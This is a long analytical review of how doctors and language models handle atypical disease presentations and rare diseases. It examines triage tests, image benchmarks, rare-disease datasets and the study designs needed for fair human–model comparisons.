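Of the 56 papers that Harada and colleagues reviewed, all but one reported some link between atypical presentations and missed, wrong or late diagnoses. The reviewers had selected papers that discussed such a link, so this near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, in one Chinese study, doctors misdiagnosed about 57% of patients whose main symptom of a heart attack, or a closely related emergency, was throat discomfort.

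Hospital records rarely show whether the doctor had enough information to do better. Experiments are more useful because every participant can see the same case. *Can clinical decision support systems be an asset in medical education?* (2023) tested medical students on two common diseases. They were close to 100% accurate on the disease that presented typically and much less accurate on the one that did not.

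Qualified doctors also do worse on atypical cases. In *Evaluating Acute Stroke Diagnosis Using Simulation Scenarios*, Liberman, Apley and colleagues (2025) had 27 neurology and emergency physicians, some of them trainees, assess simulated patients. The doctors recognised a typical stroke caused by a blocked artery every time. According to Harada and colleagues' review, 35% misdiagnosed the same kind of stroke when it caused only mild symptoms.

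The doctors also diagnosed a stroke in 83% of the simulations in which the patient really had a complex migraine. They may have been cautious, since missing a stroke is usually worse than a false alarm, or they may have been mistaken.

*Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) reports the most informative experiment. Doctors saw 100 slides of 20 common skin conditions, each with a brief patient history. A dermatologist had judged two slides of each condition typical and three atypical. First-year residents in family medicine got 44% of the slides wrong, general practitioners 33% and practising dermatologists 14.5%.

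All three groups did worse on the atypical slides, by a similar proportion. After adjusting for the number of slides of each kind, the residents and the dermatologists both made about 1.5 times as many errors on atypical slides as on typical ones. The implied gap was about 17 percentage points for the residents and 6 for the dermatologists. Expertise reduced both kinds of error by about two-thirds, but atypical cases remained just as hard relative to typical ones. The same could happen as language models improve, so a smaller gap in percentage points wouldn't necessarily mean that a model had improved especially on atypical cases.

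The dermatologists worked from the same slides and histories as the residents, so someone with more knowledge could have avoided most of the residents' errors. Some of the remaining 14.5% may have been unavoidable, because a single photograph does not always contain enough information for a diagnosis. Carelessness probably does not explain the errors, since doctors in every group took longer over the slides they got wrong.

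In a second experiment, general practitioners rated how typical some of the slides were and came back at least four weeks later to diagnose a mixture of old and new ones. They got 29% wrong among slides they had themselves rated typical and 54% among those they had rated atypical. Having seen a slide once before helped with both kinds:

| | Error rate on slides seen before | Error rate on new slides |
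|---|---|---|
| Typical | 31% | 46% |
| Atypical | 48% | 60% |

Doctors, like language models, therefore seem to benefit from having met a particular example before.

### What a fair comparison requires

Doctors are also less accurate on atypical cases, so a model's accuracy gap is little evidence of a problem specific to language models until someone compares it with the gap for people. Shikino and colleagues found that ChatGPT did worse on more atypical cases, but they didn't test doctors on the same 25 vignettes. Each vignette described a patient whom a doctor had initially misdiagnosed, so a perfect score would be the wrong human benchmark. The initial misdiagnoses would also be a poor benchmark, because those doctors may have had less information than the vignettes contained.

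The comparison depends heavily on which people are tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with humans, recommends a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That sample suits a test of general abilities but would reveal little about diagnosis, where even the doctors in Norman and colleagues' study differed threefold in their error rates. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI tests, recommends that researchers state which humans they tested, under what conditions, and how they made the comparison fair.

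*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and tools. If the model is given a written vignette and can't order an electrocardiogram, the doctors should work under the same limits.

Identical conditions can still favour either humans or machines. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses cognitive science's distinction between what a system knows (its competence) and what it does on a given occasion (its performance). A baby who drops a toy may know that objects fall but have poor control of its hands. Writing mainly about image recognition, Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task to each. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

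In diagnosis, doctors and models both work under limits that can hide what they know. In a study by Liberman and colleagues, interruptions significantly affected doctors' confidence in a diagnosis of stroke, especially when no witness could describe what had happened. A model may do worse if it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Which conditions are fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how the model and the staff perform in realistic conditions, including interruptions. A researcher who wants to know whether the model understands atypical heart attacks should remove as many of these limits as possible.

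To compare accuracy gaps, researchers also need to test both the doctors and the model on canonical and atypical cases. If the doctors take only the atypical cases, researchers can see who is more accurate on those cases, but not whose accuracy falls further. Even if the gaps are equal, the model's errors may still be avoidable, because doctors make avoidable errors too.

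## Do models miss common conditions that present unusually?

Models miss common conditions that present unusually, but it is hard to say how much more often than they miss typical presentations. The clearest comparison so far comes from medical images. Tests that use written cases are smaller, and their results can change a good deal with the required answer format.

### GPT-4 and 25 misdiagnosed patients

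In March 2024, Shikino and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 25 misdiagnosed cases that they had graded for atypicality and asked it to list possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. A Japanese medical journal had published the cases only a week earlier, so they are unlikely to have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers measured how often the right diagnosis came first (top-1 accuracy) and how often it was among the first five (top-5 accuracy).

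| Level of atypicality | Cases | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 6 | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 22% | 44% |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 (most atypical) | 6 | 0% | 17% |

Top-5 accuracy falls at every level, but each figure is based on very few patients. One more correct answer at level 3 would have doubled the score. The researchers count four correct answers at level 1 in their summary but show five in their list of individual cases, which would raise accuracy at that level from 67% to 83%.

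To test the trend, they compared top-5 accuracy on levels 1 and 2 combined with accuracy on levels 3 and 4 combined. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .048, against the usual threshold of .05). Statisticians generally prefer Fisher's exact test for groups this small, and it gives a p-value of about .10 on the counts in the case list. The decline could therefore plausibly be due to chance.

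GPT-4 also did badly on the least atypical cases (level 1), ranking the right diagnosis first for only one patient in six. Shikino and colleagues did not include canonical cases, so their results do not show how far accuracy had already fallen by level 1. The diseases also differed between levels, with asthma and caffeine poisoning in level 1 and leukaemia and rectal cancer in level 4, so some of the decline may come from the diseases rather than from how they presented. For 15 of the 25 patients, GPT-4 suggested the same wrong diagnosis that a doctor had first made, so the cases would probably have misled many readers.

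Only one of the patients, a 55-year-old woman at level 2, had a heart attack. GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis second, which counts as a failure under top-1 accuracy.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes a more recent system that questions the patient before making a diagnosis. Of the errors its developers analysed, 21 (13%) involved elderly patients with atypical presentations. Infections such as pneumonia can make old people confused or cause them to fall, and the system often mistook these symptoms for signs of a neurological problem such as Parkinson's disease. The 13% is a share of the errors, so it does not show how many such patients the system diagnosed correctly.

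### Six fingers and one kidney

In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test on 25 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They used 100 images of rare anatomical variants and 100 matching images of typical anatomy, including X-rays, scans and photographs. The questions were simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or on which side of the body the tip of the heart lies, so wrong answers are unlikely to be due to missing medical knowledge. Three medical students answered the same questions.

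| | Typical anatomy | Atypical anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% |
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% |

When the models were wrong, they often gave the textbook answer. They counted two kidneys in 96% of the cases where the patient's kidneys had fused into one, and five fingers in 74% of the cases where the patient had more than five.

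Mayer and colleagues chose questions whose textbook answer was wrong for every atypical image, which makes the gap look especially large for a model that interprets images poorly. A model that ignored the images and always gave the textbook answer would score close to 100% on typical anatomy and 0% on atypical anatomy. "Five fingers" is also a sensible guess for anyone who can't make out the image. But the students answered 83% of the atypical questions correctly from the same images, so most of the images contained enough evidence to rule out the textbook answer, and most of the models' errors were avoidable.

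The students were also less accurate on atypical anatomy than on typical anatomy, by about 8 percentage points, compared with 43 for the average model. The difference between students and models is smaller in relative terms, since students made roughly twice as many errors on atypical anatomy as on typical anatomy and the models made about two and a half times as many.

None of the remedies that the researchers tried closed the gap:

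- **Size.** In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on atypical images was 25.0% for the smallest model and 25.9% for the largest, which has over 100 times as many parameters.
- **Longer reasoning.** Giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet more time to reason changed their accuracy on atypical images by no more than 4 points.
- **A warning.** Telling the models that the image might show rare anatomy helped seven of the eight models tested, by 4 to 14 points, and made the eighth worse.

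Mayer and colleagues also tested prompts that suggested unusual anatomy, and the models failed on typical images instead. The models seem to have relied more on prior expectations than on what the images showed.

In a follow-up with clinical questions, three models chose between ways of managing a patient and did much better on the atypical cases than on the typical ones. Their written reasoning suggests that they had not recognised the atypical anatomy any better. They tended to pick the more cautious option, which happened to be right for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. So whether a model does better on typical or atypical cases can depend on the question, and a model can score well on atypical cases without recognising that they are atypical.

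The experiment provides less evidence about written cases, because a vignette that mentions a sixth finger has already identified the feature for the model. The researchers could not fully separate failures to detect a feature from failures to treat it as real. They also did not show that models give worse care to patients with unusual anatomy, and the models they tested date from 2025 or early 2026.

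### ChatGPT Health and early emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had collected 960 responses from it to test its triage recommendations, which are judgments of how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

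The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with test results and examination findings as well, for a total of 60 vignettes. Each vignette had 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race or sex, or added a friend's remark that the symptoms were nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had set the correct levels in advance.

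The best-known finding is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patients needed. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, described this as more than half of the cases that required emergency care but did not mention how few cases there were. Only four of the 60 vignettes were unambiguous emergencies, and they covered only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each of the four had 16 variants, for a total of 64 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of them, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma.

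In a supplementary test, the tool gave 128 responses about strokes, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the aorta, and none under-triaged the case. Ramaswamy told Mount Sinai that the tool did well on textbook emergencies but struggled when the danger was not immediately obvious.

In one sense, this is an accuracy gap between canonical and atypical cases, because the medical definition counts the features of advanced disease as prototypical, which makes an emergency in its early stages somewhat atypical. But the researchers compared different diseases. They did not test a textbook asthma attack, with a patient too breathless to talk, so the tool may have struggled with asthma rather than with early or subtle emergencies in general.

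A tendency to choose the middle of the urgency scale could also explain some of the errors. ChatGPT Health overestimated the urgency of 65% of the cases that patients could have managed at home, and was most accurate on the two middle levels. But it chose the most urgent level for textbook emergencies, so this tendency can't be the whole explanation.

The tool's explanations suggest that it identified the important findings but then discounted them. In one asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of respiratory failure, but treated it as reassuring that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Even when the vignette included test results, the tool under-triaged this patient in 13 of 16 responses.

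### How the answer format changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt told the model to rate urgency with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions first. People who use a chatbot at home do not set such rules. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the rules affected the result.

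Their first experiment used an asthma emergency that they had written with the help of language models. They ran it 25 times on each model in each of two formats, one that required a letter as the answer and one that let the model answer in its own words. With letter answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of the 25 runs, GPT-5.2 in 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 6. All three recommended emergency care every time when they could use their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

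An early version of the paper concluded from this experiment that the format of the test, not the ability of the models, was behind the failures. The researchers then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, and the effect went the other way. They used only one variant of each vignette, without the friend's remark or other additions, and changed the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately:

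| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers at an accepted level | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| As a patient might write | Letter | 84% | 21% |
| As a patient might write | Free text | 79% | 50% |

Free text now made the models look worse, especially on the four emergencies, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues have narrowed their claim. They now argue that the format can either raise or lower the measured failure rate, which has much better support than their earlier claim.

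The free-text answers were also better than their scores suggest. In every free-text answer scored as under-triage for the patient-style cases, the advice was to see a doctor that day. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, the models typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges, converting this advice into a letter, and they often chose C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A physician reviewed a sample of the answers and judged the two answers about these emergencies to be safe.

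With the original prompt, the six models sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in every run, with or without test results, and the asthma patient in every run that included test results. They under-triaged only the asthma vignette that gave symptoms alone, choosing emergency care in 4 of its 12 runs. The reviewing physician did not agree that the asthma patient needed an emergency department, so the other 8 runs may not be errors.

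These results don't refute the original study of ChatGPT Health. That product ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because it was unavailable in their region. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies in the plain variant that they used. Much of the 52% therefore came from the other variants, and the remarks added to a case can strongly affect triage. When the ketoacidosis case listed only symptoms, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient to the emergency department in all 8 variants without misleading reassurance, but in only 1 of the 8 with it. GPT-5.2 did so in all 16.

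Later models still under-triage some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on breathing problems in which ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. These overall rates don't separate typical from atypical patients.

### Where in the model the format matters

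A model that gives the wrong letter may have failed to recognise the emergency, or it may have recognised it but still chosen the wrong letter. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, tried to distinguish these explanations in three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They gave each model the 60 vignettes with and without an instruction to answer with a letter, and recorded its internal activity.

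They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from this activity alone whether emergency care would be an acceptable answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups. While the models were processing the patient's description, the probe scored at least 0.95 for all three. At the last step before the letter, it scored 0.87 for the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 for the larger one and only 0.53 for Qwen.

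By then, the network activity that the researchers had linked to medical content had stopped, and most of the remaining activity related to the answer options. This fits the second possibility. The models carried usable information about urgency while they processed the case, but much of it was no longer easy to detect when they had to choose a letter. GPT-5's trouble recalling stored facts is a similar failure.

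The evidence is only correlational, though. The probe's score fell by about as much before free-text answers, so the fall alone can't explain why the two formats give different results. When the researchers directly altered some of the relevant activity in the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

The effect of the format also differed between models. Requiring a letter lowered the smaller Gemma model's accuracy from 72% to 55%, but raised the larger one's from 72% to 82%. The smaller model's drop came largely from the layout of the options. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level of urgency, its accuracy rose to 70%, almost as high as in free text. Most answers that changed with the format moved by one level of urgency.

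### Strong results on published puzzles

Language models don't generally fail on unusual cases, since they don't do very badly on the cases that medical journals publish as puzzles. Since 1923, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published a series in which an expert reasons through a difficult real case before learning the answer. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, turned the series into a set of tests called CPC-Bench. Its main diagnostic tasks use 377 cases from January 2015 to February 2025. The researchers acknowledge that the series favours rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones.

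They also built CaBot, an agent that can search more than 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers. The version tested ran on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and scored 81% on the text-only tasks, compared with 76% for both o3 alone and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores combine diagnosis with other tasks, such as answering multiple-choice questions and finding the right citation for a claim, so they are not measures of diagnostic accuracy.

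In another task, Buckley and colleagues revealed each case in stages and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses at each stage. After the first stage, o3's list included the right diagnosis in 27% of cases, and by the fifth this had risen by 28 percentage points. The older GPT-4o started at 24% and gained only 15 points. o3 was only slightly better than GPT-4o with the first few facts, but it made much better use of the later ones.

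In a blind comparison, doctors also rated CaBot's written reasoning higher on average than that of the journal's experts. Memorisation probably explains little of this success, because the models did about as well on cases published after their training data ended.

These cases are easier to diagnose than unusual patients in a clinic. An editor has collected the relevant findings and left out much of the irrelevant detail, so the text usually contains enough evidence to reject the obvious diagnosis. The style of a journal puzzle may also steer a model towards an unusual answer, whereas only the symptoms could do that for GPT-4 in Shikino and colleagues' cases. The series also has no ordinary cases for comparison, so a model could score highly on it and still be much less accurate on atypical cases than on typical ones.

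CaBot, using the newer GPT-5.4, did less well on messier referral letters for patients whose previous doctors could not diagnose them. Its first choice matched the specialists' confirmed or suspected diagnosis for 35 of 72 patients, but for only 6 of 26 in a subset whose letters did not mention the diagnosis.

### Incomplete information is a different problem

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026) seems to contradict the good results on puzzle cases. The study tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 teaching cases from a medical manual. The models received each case in stages, starting with the patient's history and symptoms. At the first stage they had to list the conditions that could explain the findings (a differential diagnosis). According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning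 Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model failed at this more than 80% of the time but named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

The 80% figure depends on a very strict definition of failure. The manual's questions ask the reader to select every correct option from a list, and Rao and colleagues counted a question as failed if the model missed any correct option or included a wrong one. Suppose a question offers eight possible diagnoses and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole question right about 17% of the time (0.8 to the power 8), a failure rate of 83%. Over all types of question, the models' average accuracy was between 81% and 90%. The journal article also describes the failure rate for differential diagnosis as "often exceeding" 80%, which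 is a little more cautious than the press release.

Differential diagnosis was still the models' weakest area under both scoring methods. Rao and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a single answer too early. Their tests may understate the models' abilities because the researchers left optional reasoning settings off and did not allow searching.

Rao and colleagues did not grade the 29 cases for how typical they were, so their study did not measure the effect of atypicality. Even a canonical case is ambiguous at the start. A patient who has so far reported only chest pain could have a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung or a pulled muscle, and a good list of possible diagnoses would include all three. The diagnosis is hard at that stage because most of the evidence is missing, while an atypical case can remain hard to diagnose after all the usual questions have been answered.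 The researchers also did not test doctors on the same questions, so it is unclear how many doctors would have matched the manual's list exactly.

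## Do models fail on rare diseases, or on unusual patients who have them?

Rare diseases and unusual presentations both seem to lower accuracy. Models do worse on rarer diseases, and the patients they diagnose correctly tend to match the published description of their disease more closely. It is less clear how much each factor contributes, partly because researchers have often written the least about the rarest diseases.

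Doctors usually call a disease rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. A model that fails to diagnose a patient with Friedreich's ataxia may have learned too little about the disease, or it may have learned the usual form well but failed because this patient's illness began outside the nervous system. To separate these explanations, researchers would need several patients with each disease, graded by how typical their symptoms are. They could then measure the effect of typicality by comparing patients with the same disease, and the effect of rarity by comparing equally typical patients with rarer and more common diseases. None of the main studies has this design, so the evidence is indirect.

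### Matching the documented profile

*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on typicality. The researchers used software to search the records of 1,000 hospital patients for mentions of rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results, leaving 145 patients with 192 rare-disease diagnoses. The software then extracted the other findings from each patient's notes, about 128 on average. The researchers gave each list of findings to five open-weight models (ones anyone can download) and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, included 40.1% of the diagnoses among its ten suggestions and ranked 20.3% first.

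The researchers also compared each patient with the profile of their disease in Orphanet, a European database that lists the known features of rare diseases and how often each occurs. On average, patients whose disease made the top ten shared more features with the profile than patients whose disease did not. This is what one would expect if models did better on typical patients.

The result from Eiz AlDin and colleagues could also be due to how well each disease has been studied. A well-studied disease tends to have a longer profile, which gives its patients more features to share, and a model will have been trained on more text about it. Because the study compared patients with different diseases, it does not show that a model would miss an unusual patient with a disease it normally recognises.

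They also argue that missing information did not cause most of the failures, since even the patients the models missed typically had at least one feature from the disease's profile. But one shared feature is weak evidence, because some features appear in the profiles of more than 1,000 rare diseases.

The 40.1% figure has other limits. None of the five models was a frontier model, and the software may have extracted some findings wrongly. Many of the 128 findings probably had nothing to do with the rare disease. For example, the notes of a patient admitted with pneumonia would mostly describe pneumonia, even if the patient also had a rare blood disorder. So the test partly measured how well the models ignored irrelevant details.

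### Textbook descriptions and real patients

Models can do well on rare diseases when the description is canonical. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, cite an earlier study of 63 genetic conditions by Flaharty and colleagues. Each description was "textbook-like", with two to five characteristic features. The models listed the right condition in their top ten 81–89% of the time.

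Reese and colleagues tested seven models on 5,213 real patients who, between them, had 378 genetic diseases. The patients came from Phenopacket Store, a public collection of published case reports converted into lists of standard medical terms. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, listed the right disease in its top ten for only 36.8% of patients and ranked it first for 23.6%.

The difference of more than 40 percentage points suggests that models recognise many rare diseases in their textbook form but miss them in real patients. The comparison is rough because Flaharty and colleagues may have chosen better-known conditions. They also graded the answers by hand, while Reese and colleagues used software.

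Many of the models' errors were avoidable. Reese and colleagues gave the same findings to Exomiser, a conventional program that compares patients with documented disease profiles. It put the right disease in its top ten for 58.5% of patients. For at least a fifth of the patients, then, Exomiser's list included the right disease and o1-preview's did not. The comparison may favor Exomiser slightly, because its profiles may draw on some of the same case reports, and some of the researchers helped develop it.

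Exomiser still missed the other 41.5%. Since it works by matching profiles, this mostly means the patients' findings fitted ten or more other diseases at least as well as the correct one. Without a genetic test, even an ideal reasoner might do badly on those patients.

### Does accuracy follow prevalence?

Accuracy generally falls as diseases become rarer. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), a test with simulated patients, the baseline system diagnosed 56.3% of common diseases, 55.4% of uncommon ones and 37.1% of rare ones.

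In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper fall among rare diseases alone, using 2,000 patients from Phenopacket Store. Eight small open-weight models ranked the right disease first for about 40% of patients whose disease affects at least one person in 100,000. For patients with rarer diseases, none did so for more than 4.6%. The far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 18.6% on these rarer diseases, and 22.4% when it could reason before answering.

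A few diseases with many patients produced much of that fall. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models were two to six times as accurate on the less rare diseases, rather than roughly nine times or more. Fewer than half of the 780 diseases in the collection had a documented prevalence.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, pooled 15 studies and compared the benchmarks behind them. They used a stricter definition of "ultra-rare", fewer than one person in a million. For every 10-point rise in a benchmark's share of ultra-rare diseases, accuracy was 5.8 points lower on average. These are the results for the better models working without outside help:

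| Benchmark | Share of diseases that are ultra-rare | Patients per disease | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 3.7 | 32–46% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16–20% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7.2–8.5 | 20–24% |

Prevalence cannot explain the difference between RareBench and MAC Medline, which have almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases. MAC Medline has one patient per disease, taken from case reports published after 2022, so those patients are less likely to appear in the models' training data. The reviewers rated 18 of the 19 results in the meta-analysis at high risk of this kind of contamination, and the exception was the result on MAC Medline. MAC Medline's patients may also be less typical, since journals favour surprising cases, but the reviewers did not measure typicality.

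How well models describe a disease seems to depend much less on its prevalence. In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) prompted six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list the main features of 10,892 rare diseases. Of all the features in either a model's list or the disease's documented profile, typically fewer than a tenth appeared in both. But this overlap had no meaningful correlation with how common the disease was.

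The models' lists were still useful. When Groza and colleagues loaded Claude's lists into a conventional ranking program, the program identified patients' diseases about as often as it did with Orphanet's profiles. When they instead gave the patients' findings directly to the models, the models seldom ranked the right disease in the top ten for more than 10% of patients. Strict matching of disease names partly explains these low scores, which rose when the researchers accepted broader names. The result also fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models recall facts less well in reverse order, in this case from symptoms to disease.

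Accuracy also varies widely among diseases that are not especially rare. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, gave models 2,176 hospital cases covering 42 diseases and had them order tests before making a diagnosis. Larger Llama and Qwen models generally did better across the diseases, but average accuracy differed greatly from one disease to another.

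Zhou and colleagues call the resulting curve a long tail and suggest that models may struggle with rare or complex diseases. But they did not compare accuracy with prevalence, and any set of diseases sorted from highest to lowest accuracy will give a falling curve. They also chose diseases that appear in medical exam questions, so few of them can be very obscure.

### Does accuracy follow what people have written?

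Language models learn about diseases only from text, so the number of publications about a disease should predict their accuracy on it better than the number of patients who have it, but few researchers have tested this directly.

Jiang and colleagues compared rarer and less rare diseases that appear about equally often in text. The gap in accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against the explanation that models do worse on rarer diseases because less is written about them. But the researchers found too few matching pairs of diseases to rule that explanation out.

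Two other results support it. In one study covered by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, researchers gave a small model extra training on rare-disease cases. It then ranked the right disease first for 47.6% of new patients whose disease was in the training set, but only 7.0% of those whose disease was not.

In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on 873 patients from Phenopacket Store. Working from memory, it ranked the right disease first for 22.9% of them. Accuracy was only 10.7% for diseases that the researchers could not link to Orphanet, which they took as a sign that a disease was newly described or poorly indexed. With expert-written instructions and search tools, the model scored about 60% on both groups. So enough had been written about these diseases to diagnose them, but the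 model had not learned it or could not recall it. The tools may also have made the test too easy if they found the patients' own case reports.

Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, varied the amount of relevant text in a different way. They wrote vignettes of 4,917 patients with 360 genetic diseases, also from Phenopacket Store, in ten languages. The diseases and patients stayed the same, so any large difference in accuracy would have to come from the language. English accounts for about 43% of web pages, and each of the other nine languages for between 1.0% (Czech) and 5.4% (German).

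GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of the English cases. In the other languages, the score ranged from 16.9% in Japanese to 20.6% in Dutch. It was 18.0% in Czech, which has about one-fortieth as much web text as English. A medical model based on Llama did slightly better in several languages than in English.

GPT-4o therefore seems able to use medical knowledge it learned mostly in one language when working in another. Language is unlikely to explain low accuracy on rare diseases, at least for languages as widely used as these. However, the vignettes were lists of translated terms and the models had to name the diseases in English, so notes written by a Czech doctor might be harder.

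Most of these large studies took their patient records from Phenopacket Store, so their results are not independent. These records are only as complete as the original case reports, and many come from tables rather than full patient descriptions.

### Patients whom other doctors could not diagnose

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is an American programme for people whose illnesses remain unexplained after standard investigations. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on summaries of 90 of the network's patients. The median time from first symptoms to the end of the evaluation was 7.6 years. GPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for 13.3% of patients, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 10.0%. The network's physicians had reached the exact diagnosis through clinical review for 5.6%.

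This is weak evidence that the models were better than the physicians. GPT-4o found 12 diagnoses and the physicians 5, and the significance test treated the physicians' rate as if it were exact. The models also got credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in two lists of possibilities, while the physicians' figure counts diagnoses they made.

These patients are an extreme sample because other doctors had already failed to diagnose them. Someone with the ordinary form of a well-known rare disease would probably have been diagnosed before reaching the network. The remaining patients may have an obscure disease, an unusual form of a better-known one, or both, and their records may be incomplete. We should expect low accuracy on these patients, and we can't tell from it which of these problems is the cause.

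Newer models have improved only modestly on such patients. In June 2026, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues reported that GPT-5.3 ranked the right disease first for 16.7% of 515 network patients and in the top five for 25.6%. Search tools and instructions adapted to atypical patients raised the first figure by only 3.7 points, to 20.4%. A similar system had gained 33 points on published cases.

If the main problem had been that the network's patients had obscure diseases, looking up those diseases should have helped more. The small gain suggests that many of these patients did not resemble the available descriptions of their disease, though incomplete records could also explain it.

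More information seems to help. In another study covered by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, a system called DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57.2% of cases using only the patients' clinical features, and in 69.1% when it also had genetic sequencing data. But the two groups of patients may have differed, so the genetic data may not account for the whole difference.

### The RareAlert case collection

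A much larger collection could help separate rarity from typicality. In *RareAlert*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 158,666 cases, including 38,737 that involve a rare disease and together cover more than 7,000 conditions. (They call the collection RareBench, but it is different from the older benchmark of that name.) They searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for case reports on every disease in Orphanet and took at most 100 reports for each, which keeps the most-published diseases from dominating the collection. The other cases came from the hospital database that Eiz AlDin and colleagues used.

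Chen and colleagues used the collection for screening, where a model predicts from first-visit information whether a patient has any rare disease. GPT-5 scored 0.905, meaning it would give a randomly chosen patient with a rare disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without one about 90% of the time. The researchers' own small model scored 0.917.

Screening is easier than naming the disease, and it may have been easier still because of where the cases came from. If most of the rare cases came from journals and most of the others from hospital notes, a model could partly tell them apart by their writing style.

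The collection averages about five patients per rare condition, so researchers could use it to compare patients who have the same disease. They would first have to grade how closely each patient matches the disease's documented profile, and they would need more typical patients than case reports usually supply.

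## What happens when one decisive detail of a familiar case is changed?

Models often keep giving the familiar answer after the detail that made it right has changed. Reasoning models do this less than older models on several tests, and on one test the best of them now match doctors. But in most of the studies no doctors tried the same cases, so it is hard to say how many of the mistakes a good doctor would avoid.

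Psychologists call this habit the Einstellung effect. In an experiment published in 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water using three jars. The first few problems all had the same roundabout solution. When a later problem had a much simpler one, many people still used the roundabout method. The medical equivalent is to recognise a familiar disease from its usual setting and overlook the one finding that suggests a different diagnosis.

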